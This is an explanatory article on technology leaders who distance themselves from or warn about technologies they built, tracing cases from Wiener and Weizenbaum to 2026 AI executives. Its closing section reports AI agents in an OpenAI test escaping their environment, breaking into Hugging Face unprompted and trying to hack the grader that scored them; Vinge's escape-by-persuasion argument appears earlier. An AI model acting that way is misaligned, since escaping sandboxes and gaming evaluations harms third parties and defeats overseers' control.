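# Technology leaders who warn about the AI they build: their claims, their motives and how they were received

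## What counts as stepping back, and what the warnings are about

Some of the people who built or led major technologies have later distanced themselves from what they made, and several heads of artificial-intelligence companies now warn that advanced AI could escape human control. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. In the same essay they called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and both men kept their jobs.

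Stepping back means publicly distancing oneself from a product one built or led, whether by resigning, expressing regret, withholding the product or asking for limits on it. The cases take four forms. Some people leave and speak, as the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton did when he resigned from Google in 2023. Some leave and found a rival, as the founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did. All of them had worked at OpenAI, the blogger Alberto notes in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Some come to regret a product years later, as the former Facebook vice-president Chamath Palihapitiya did in 2017, when he spoke of his guilt about helping the social network grow. Others stay in charge while warning, as Altman does. He expressed no regret about ChatGPT. In an anniversary post he called the first version a "bumbling preview" of something that had since become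 good, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4*.

The forms of stepping back overlap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI to found a rival, which he now runs while warning about AI. A founder who leaves in this way distances himself from one company and its leaders but adds another developer of the technology. Alberto describes a chain in which xAI exists to keep Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to keep OpenAI from winning, and OpenAI to keep DeepMind from winning. That is a caricature of the companies' histories, but it shows why founding a new company is awkward to count as stepping back.

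Staying in charge while warning is the most disputed of these forms, because the speaker keeps both the rewards of the product and the power to hold it back. Someone who resigns usually gives up pay and influence, which listeners can take as some evidence of belief, but a chief executive can issue a warning and give up nothing. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) makes this complaint sarcastically, wishing that Altman knew someone in a position to do something about it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not state where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, The Washington Post had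 already reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

A leader who warns about AI while building it can argue that if one frontier company (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) stops alone, it may only hand the lead to a less careful one. On this view, he does more good by staying and pressing for rules that bind everybody. Altman and Brockman argue along these lines. They add that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", though they give no figure. But so far a worried leader and a calculating one would act the same way, since both would keep building, ask for shared rules and blame their rivals for the pace. Telling them apart takes more evidence, above all what a leader does once acting on the warning goes against his interests.

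A leader here is someone with the power to direct what a company builds: a founder, chief executive, chief scientist or senior head of research. Ordinary researchers lack that power, but their resignations are a useful comparison. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Alberto, Coxon's post, his first on the platform, had 140 million views. A departing researcher has little reason to promote his employer's products or seek regulation that favours it. When he gives much the same warning as his former chief executive, the company's commercial interest cannot fully explain the warning.

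The comparison is limited because people who resign in alarm are probably more alarmed than the colleagues who stay. Alberto claims that Coxon is in the majority, but he supports this only with statements from four other employees of the two companies. One of them, Jakub Pachocki, is OpenAI's chief scientist and so counts as a leader himself. Alberto is more convincing when he observes that reporters prefer stories about people who move between AI companies. Those who leave the industry for good get less attention, so the public record probably undercounts them.

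### The basic terms

People who give these warnings often use the same terms to mean different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets a higher bar, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so two leaders who give different dates for AGI may still agree about the technology.

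Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) placed it above AGI, as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". In 2023 the company said that stopping the development of AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In 2026 Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. These positions do not contradict each other, because the earlier one concerns AGI and the later one superintelligence, but the tone has changed.

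A machine could also be smarter than people in more than one way. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, separated "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from a strong kind that differs from us in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the fast kind.

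Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better still at building AI. Descriptions differ on how much of this work AI must do. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes AI that automates most of it. Landymore describes models that build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. A company could meet Williams's description while its staff still chose every research goal and approved every training run.

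Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops in which AI could help build better AI, by improving software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop would probably come first, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory. Software improvements alone might be enough for rapid and accelerating progress. If not, improvements in software and chip technology together might be. A claim that self-improvement "has begun" therefore doesn't establish how far it can go.

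Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Vinge did not expect confinement to prevent this. He imagined a person shut in a house, with only limited contact with the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

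Altman and Brockman have a wider worry. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI (roughly, AI with the goals its makers intended) may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Such a system might not act against anyone's wishes, but people could no longer tell whether it did, or do anything about it. This is why they want the first capability threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

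### Three meanings of "singularity"

Writers on AI often call all this the singularity, a hypothesised point after which machine-driven change is too fast for people to predict or follow. The word is older than the argument about superhuman machines. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology's acceleration towards "some essential singularity" in human history. To Vinge, von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

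The argument about machines comes from I. J. Good, a statincian who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; dated 1965 in most accounts) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

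Good's steps make it plausible that improvement could continue, but they don't show whether it would speed up. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who accepts the intelligence explosion, wrote that the process runs away when each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If this average is *k*, one improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total approaches 2 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the total keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Good's definition gives no value for *k*, which depends on how much harder each new improvement is to find than the last. Much of the later disagreement about recursive self-improvement is about the value of *k*.

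Good changed his mind about where the intelligence explosion would lead. His paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, in biographical notes written in the third person for an award, he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over. Nobody read the notes aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat published the passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* after Good's former assistant gave him a copy. This reversal is not stepping back in the sense above, because Good had changed his mind about an idea and nobody had built the machine.

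Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. He thought Good had captured the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Unpredictability mattered most to him. Once minds greater than ours drive progress, he argued, the models people use to forecast the future stop working. He compared the change to the rise of humankind among the animals. He wrote that he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what the world might look like if it never came, with hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. He thought laws would not prevent it, because whoever forbade such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first.

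Decades before today's chatbots were on sale, Vinge in 1993 and Good in 1998 both thought that competition would make superhuman machines very hard to stop. Today's chief executives therefore cannot have invented the argument to promote their products, though they may still find it convenient.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil understands the singularity in terms of accelerating change. He extends exponential trends, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), to predict when machines will pass some threshold. He dates the singularity to 2045, according to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong.

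Yudkowsky sorted these views into three schools and observed that their modest versions support one another but their strong versions conflict. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong form of Vinge's view rules this out because nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do. The strong form of Good's view also rules it out, because progress should become faster than Moore's law predicts once machines do the designing.

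People still use all three senses of "singularity", sometimes without the word. Altman and Brockman never mention a singularity in their essay, but their fear of systems beyond human understanding is close to Vinge's. Amodei published an essay the same day. According to Landymore, his chief concern was that AI might be nearing recursive self-improvement, which is Good's intelligence explosion. If a date predicted from a Kurzweil-style curve passed without the predicted event, that would be weak evidence against either concern.

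### Sincere, right, or profiting

Three questions about any such warning are easy to confuse. Is the speaker sincere? Is the speaker right? Does the speaker profit?

Evidence on one of these questions is often mistaken for evidence on another. Williams, for instance, rejects the idea that believers in imminent superintelligence are charlatans like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company, Theranos, collapsed in a fraud scandal. He points out that many well-informed people, including AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records, take the prospect seriously. That is strong evidence against a general charge of fraud, but weaker evidence for the forecast, since informed people can share a mistake. It also doesn't show whether a particular chief executive means what he says. Landymore's joke is about Altman's conduct, and Altman's warning could be correct even if he ignores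 it.

Whether a warning is sincere, whether it is correct and whether it is profitable are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. A chief executive may, for example, believe his warning, be wrong about it, and raise more money because he gave it.

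## Earlier cases, from Norbert Wiener to Geoffrey Hinton

Scientists and engineers distanced themselves from their own work long before AI companies existed. Many of the objections AI leaders now face date back to these earlier cases.

### Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, so that a gun could aim there. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, traces how Wiener came to see the predictor as a model of the enemy's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and eventually of feedback in living things generally. After the war this idea grew into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

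The atomic bomb changed Norbert Wiener's mind about sharing his wartime research. A research scientist at an aircraft company, who was working on controlled missiles, asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for a wartime defence committee. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He also argued that the scientists who built the bomb had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

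Wiener knew that refusing to share the paper would not keep it secret. It belonged to a government body, and the man who wanted it could ask for it there, so Wiener was protesting only for form's sake. He published his letter in the Atlantic Monthly so that other scientists could decide what they would do in his place. His position was awkward because he also thought that wartime secrecy would be the death of science if it continued in peacetime. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas, but he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

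Albert Einstein publicly approved of Wiener's refusal. The Atlantic's editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists who had served in the war. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist weekly Labor Action, disagreed. He thought most scientists were enjoying the public's esteem and their unexpected pay rises. He called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and considered Wiener's critics less moral but more logical. Fenwick was right about the practical effect, since missile research went on without Wiener.

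Soon after his 1947 letter about weapons, Wiener turned to thinking machines, in widely read books and in an essay that went unpublished for more than sixty years. The New York Times invited the essay in 1949, asking him to describe what the "ultimate machine age" would be like. Its Sunday editor asked for a rewrite and Wiener supplied one, but the newspaper never ran it. According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), an independent scholar found the essay in MIT's archives in December 2012. In it Wiener gave a warning close to what people now mean by loss of control. He wrote that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible defiance of their wishes.

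### Joseph Weizenbaum

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, in the mid-1960s. The program looked for keywords in what a user typed and applied a rule to turn the sentence into a reply. Someone who typed "I am sad" might get back "How long have you been sad?" When no rule fitted, ELIZA produced a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum gave it the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world, though he later said he might have come up with a bartender if he had thought for ten minutes longer.

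ELIZA's users changed Weizenbaum's mind. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* repeats his recollection that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Some people were hard to persuade that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum detested the idea of using such programs as therapists, but Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had once collaborated with him, wanted to use them for treatment, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of computer therapists in something like telephone booths.

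In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can. He reasoned that a computer learns from a different kind of life than a person does, so its intelligence must always be alien to some human concerns. This objection did not depend on machines being limited, and he wrote that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain.

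John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called Joseph Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum's view was hard to determine because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy also linked the book to the politics of the "new left" and to academic quarrels within MIT. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that people had once used "pinko" and "commie" for the same purpose as "new left".

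Besides trading insults, McCarthy and Weizenbaum had a more serious argument about computer therapy. McCarthy held that it would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He feared that people treated by a machine would come to regard themselves as objects. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personality. By that definition, both men would have rejected a treatment that damaged the patient as a person, but they disagreed about whether a computer's treatment had to do so. Nobody could test this yet, and McCarthy himself thought that work on a computer therapist was premature.

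McCarthy agreed to drop the remark about the new left unless he could find a clearer way to put it, and he admitted that he had overstated science's place as a source of knowledge. But he did not change his position on who may stop research. He argued that if Weizenbaum persuaded people that Colby's work was obscene, they would start asking how to prevent it, and he thought Weizenbaum was helping a movement that wanted the power to approve or reject scientific work. He challenged Weizenbaum to debate the matter at MIT.

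Other scientists were kinder, including the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who found both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in the book. In a note attached to his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Lederberg wrote that the New York Times Book Review had asked for the review and accepted it but, so far as he knew, never printed it.

Weizenbaum stayed at MIT until he retired in 1988, even though he regarded it as practically a branch of the Defense Department, and he kept up his criticism until he died in 2008. He warned that governments and other large organisations would use speech recognition for eavesdropping, and McCarthy accused him of inventing a sinister motive for the Pentagon's research. Weizenbaum denied saying that the Pentagon paid for the research in order to snoop. He had written that its chief sponsor saw the project as a step towards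 an automated battlefield, and the eavesdropping was his own opinion of what would follow once the technology existed. Smithsonian magazine points out that such uses are no longer theoretical, as later arguments over government surveillance have shown.

### Bill Joy

Bill Joy developed the vi text editor and led the design of Berkeley Unix, an operating system whose source code other programmers could study and copy. Manifest Technology describes the spread of Berkeley Unix through the computer industry as almost viral. By 2000 Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and self-replicating technology had become his main fear.

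Joy traced his unease to meeting Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Until then, he had regarded Kurzweil's predictions about intelligent machines as science fiction. In the April 2000 issue of Wired he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay about genetics, nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) and robotics. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and a large organisation, but Joy thought the new technologies would put mass destruction "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", as quoted on the eve of publication in a news report on the website of IATP, a farm-policy institute. He thought anything that could copy itself would be even harder to contain.

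He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited America's abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the doctors' Hippocratic oath. Most of the research he wanted to stop was other people's. He stayed at Sun until 2003 and later became a venture capitalist.

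Some of the reaction had little to do with Joy's argument. He had quoted a passage about human control of machines that he found in one of Kurzweil's books. It was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs. The Register (2000) wrote that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation.

In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and he preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight to giving up research. He also remarked that the warnings were not entirely new and owed much of their attention to Joy's credibility.

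John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid accepted that self-replicating technology was a serious challenge but doubted the forecast itself. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) objected to the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy, which considers only the technology and so makes its course look inevitable. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, neither of which had happened. Genetic engineering had looked unstoppable until protests and consumer boycotts slowed it down.

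This is a good objection to any forecast that ignores how people will react. It is a weaker objection to giving the warning, since warnings are part of what people react to. Wired returned to the essay in 2008 and reported that none of the three technologies had reached the level Joy's scenario required. That counts against expecting an early disaster, but Joy was writing about the whole century.

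### The social media regrets

The regrets that technology leaders voiced in 2017 and 2018 concerned products that billions of people already used. In November 2017 Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, told Axios that the company's builders had asked themselves how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Likes and comments gave users a small reward that prompted them to post more. He called this "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", and said that its designers had understood what they were doing and had done it anyway.

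Parker had left Facebook more than a decade earlier, so he gave up nothing there by speaking, and he proposed no particular remedy. The interview is still valuable as testimony because he gave an unflattering account of his own group's intentions. Chamath Palihapitiya made similar remarks the same month. When the press reported them in December, Facebook replied that he had not worked there for over six years and that it had been a very different company in his time.

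Brian Acton broke more sharply with Facebook. He and Jan Koum founded WhatsApp, an ad-free messaging service, and sold it to Facebook in 2014. Acton left in 2017, giving up a large block of unvested shares, after a dispute over how WhatsApp should make money. Facebook wanted targeted advertising, while he had suggested charging users a small fee. In March 2018, during a scandal over Facebook users' data, he wrote on Twitter that it was time to delete Facebook. He also put $50m into a foundation to support Signal, a rival messaging service without advertising.

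That September, Acton told Forbes that he had sold his users' privacy for a larger benefit and lived with that choice every day. David Marcus, a senior Facebook executive, replied that it was "low-class" to attack the people and the company that had made him a billionaire. Marcus also disputed Acton's account of the disagreements inside the company, but people remembered the charge of ingratitude, which has no bearing on whether targeted advertising would weaken WhatsApp users' privacy.

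The Irish writer Maria Farrell, who had worked for years on internet policy, made a different complaint in "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay of March 2020. The biblical prodigal son comes home only after losing everything, but the technology executives she described kept their money and connections, and audiences welcomed them as authorities on the damage. The activists and researchers who had objected from the start, often harming their careers, still struggled for attention and funding. She thought this also shaped the remedies, because former insiders tend to want a better-behaved industry rather than a less powerful one.

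Farrell's criticism is about who gets a hearing, so it would hold even if every convert were sincere and right. It fits Parker better than Acton, who had objected to advertising before he sold WhatsApp and who funded an alternative afterwards. Her criticism also suggests judging later converts by whether they credit or help the people who raised the same concerns first.

### Elon Musk

Elon Musk warned about AI before he started building it, which is the reverse of the usual order. In 2014 he was known for Tesla's electric cars and SpaceX's rockets, but he had also invested in the AI company DeepMind, partly, he said, to keep an eye on it. That August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

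In January 2015 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories, who included the physicist Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers, recommended research on making AI systems robust, beneficial and obedient to human intentions, but did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. Musk gave the institute $10m for such research.

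That December Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others as a non-profit laboratory, partly to offset Google, which had by then bought DeepMind. He left its board in February 2018, and OpenAI gave a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work as the reason. In 2024 OpenAI published emails from before his departure in which he sought control of a planned for-profit arm and favoured attaching the laboratory to Tesla. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so the company had good reason to choose emails that made him look bad. But they are his own words, and they show that he wanted much of the power over AI that he feared would become concentrated.

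Other executives dismissed such warnings. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Musk answered that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

In March 2023 Musk signed another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for every laboratory to pause training of the most powerful systems. According to Nevada company records, he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared. When he announced the company in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He could have been sincere, but a competitor who had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up could have said the same, and the dates make that explanation hard to dismiss. His warnings about AI are harder to explain by xAI's interests,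 since they began nine years before the company existed.

### The pause letter and its signatories

The institute published the letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute described AI laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race" and called for a halt of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading company paused. More than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed at the start. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the number of signatures passed 50,000 within two months.

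Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, wanted to know why people had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, 21 through personal conversations and the rest through one of two online forms. The study was coursework and had not been peer-reviewed. The people who answered may well have differed from those who didn't. Interviewees also read and approved how the students portrayed them, which guards against misquotation but may have softened some opinions.

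Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong thing to ask for. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

The signatories wanted to slow the AI race and get people's attention. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would help cautious companies justify their caution. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. Many signatories worried about immediate harms, such as misinformation, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Several mentioned people's attachment to chatbots, which had worried Weizenbaum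 earlier. A few feared human extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), returned to Wiener's warning. He said that people give a machine an objective that is not quite what they want, and can't predict how the machine will satisfy it. Barto had worked close to this technical problem for decades, and his concern about it did not depend on a forecast about superintelligence.

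The study is too small to show what share of all signatories feared extinction, but it does show that a signature is poor evidence of that fear. This is a problem for both the letter's admirers and its critics. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had called the letter misleading and criticized its focus on "sci-fi" dangers. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec reached would have agreed with them about which dangers mattered most.

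The students also spoke to Yu-Ting Kuo, who had not signed. Kuo had founded Microsoft's computer-vision group and retired as a corporate vice-president in 2021. In 2015 his team had released facial-recognition software, excited to make the technology available to everyone, and had not considered that government agencies might use it to harm citizens. "I regret it," he said. He used to tell himself that technology is neutral, but now called that his excuse. His regret got none of the publicity that followed Musk's signature, although Kuo was more directly responsible for the product in question.

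### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton took up neural networks, mathematical systems that learn from data, as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built one that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44m, and Hinton worked at Google for a decade. Sutskever later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

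For most of that time Hinton thought that computers handled language less well than people do, but the newest chatbots changed his mind. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that a large language model has perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet contains far more knowledge than any one person has. He concluded that it might have a better way of learning. Thousands of copies of a model can also each learn from different data and share the results with all the others, which people cannot do. He had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but now thought it would happen sooner. His record as a forecaster was mixed, since he had been wrong in 2016 about how soon AI would replace radiologists.

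Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in April 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, according to The Press Democrat's *'The Godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. He had not signed the pause letter or a separate warning by 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly while he still had the job. After some readers took his departure for an attack on Google, he wrote that the company had acted very responsibly. He said part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

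In the 1980s, Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which funded most American AI research at the time. This makes it harder to believe that his moral concerns about his work began at 75, and it makes his case similar to Wiener's.

Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied only that the company remained committed to a responsible approach. Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton, called the idea that AI might threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who ran the Signal Foundation, raised Farrell's objection almost word for word, asking where Hinton had been when colleagues were taking risks to speak up. She had in mind Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language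 models. When CNN asked Hinton about this, he said that those researchers' concerns were not as existentially serious as his own. He did badly by Farrell's test, but his treatment of Gebru is not evidence about whether he was right about AI.

### What recurred and what was new

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

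Nearly everyone in these cases suspected that the technology would go ahead without them, but they drew opposite conclusions. Wiener refused to send the engineer his paper even though he knew the engineer could get it elsewhere. Musk decided that a pause was unrealistic and founded a company. Believing that someone else will build a technology doesn't settle what a person ought to do about it, though people often give that belief as their reason.

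Colleagues' replies were also similar from case to case. McCarthy brought up Weizenbaum's politics, Joy's detractors brought up the Unabomber, and Marcus told Acton to be grateful. Such replies are easier to make than Brown and Duguid's, which required explaining how society slows a technology down.

The danger these people warned about had shifted by 2023. Wiener feared generals, and Acton feared an advertising business. Joy worried about robots, but much of his essay was about what small groups of people might do. Hinton worried about bad actors too, but he also feared that the machines themselves might take over.

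The speakers' position had changed even more. Wiener and Weizenbaum were professors, and Parker and Acton had already left the company they criticised. Now the heads of three leading AI companies were warning of extinction from the technology they were competing to build. None of the three had signed the pause letter, which would have committed them to stopping work for six months, and the one-sentence statement they did sign did not commit them to any specific action.

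## What the leaders warned of in 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies went further than the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They published essays about that risk, and by November some were proposing limits on their own companies' work.

### The warnings in order

On 26 January, Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He asked readers to picture a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates working together at machine speed. He doubted that human institutions were mature enough for such power and, Quartz reported, described the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap. But he also told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way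 and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called parts of that passage a straw man and complained that Amodei asked for too little.

In February the warnings came from staff. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Another OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, wrote that he finally felt the existential threat of AI. Axios added that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without great harm.

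In July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Constantin counts 1,134 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, counts more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The letter asked for the means to slow down, a smaller request than the six-month halt in the 2023 pause letter, but this time the signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down.

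In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 3 September, Sam Altman said that "it has all gone quite well so far" and that he did not want to sound "too doomer". Three days later his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in an essay, *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a standard.

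Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September (Nolan dates it a day earlier). Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

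On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down, using the phrase from the July letter. As Infobae observed in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point and differed only in his response to it. Coxon resigned, while Amodei meant to keep building and committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders inspect its work.

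Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted a warning he had made in 2023, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council. According to The Tribune, Altman said that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control.

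Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published his warning on 22 November. He feared that people could lose control of AI that improves itself without constraints, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. Common Dreams reported that he rejected a "handover" of society to AI and asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. Meta's leaders had included two of the best-known sceptics of such fears, Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun.

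The year's last two major statements appeared on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay on limits to superintelligence, and Amodei published a sequel with proposals for legislation.

### The Hugging Face incident

Several of the September statements refer to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. A large group of agents got out of the test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective". He wrote that they sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

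Pachocki noted that the agents kept to a rule against trying to trick people into helping them, although they broke other limits that OpenAI had taught them to respect in other settings. He concluded that this kind of training can work well on average and still fail in situations it did not cover.

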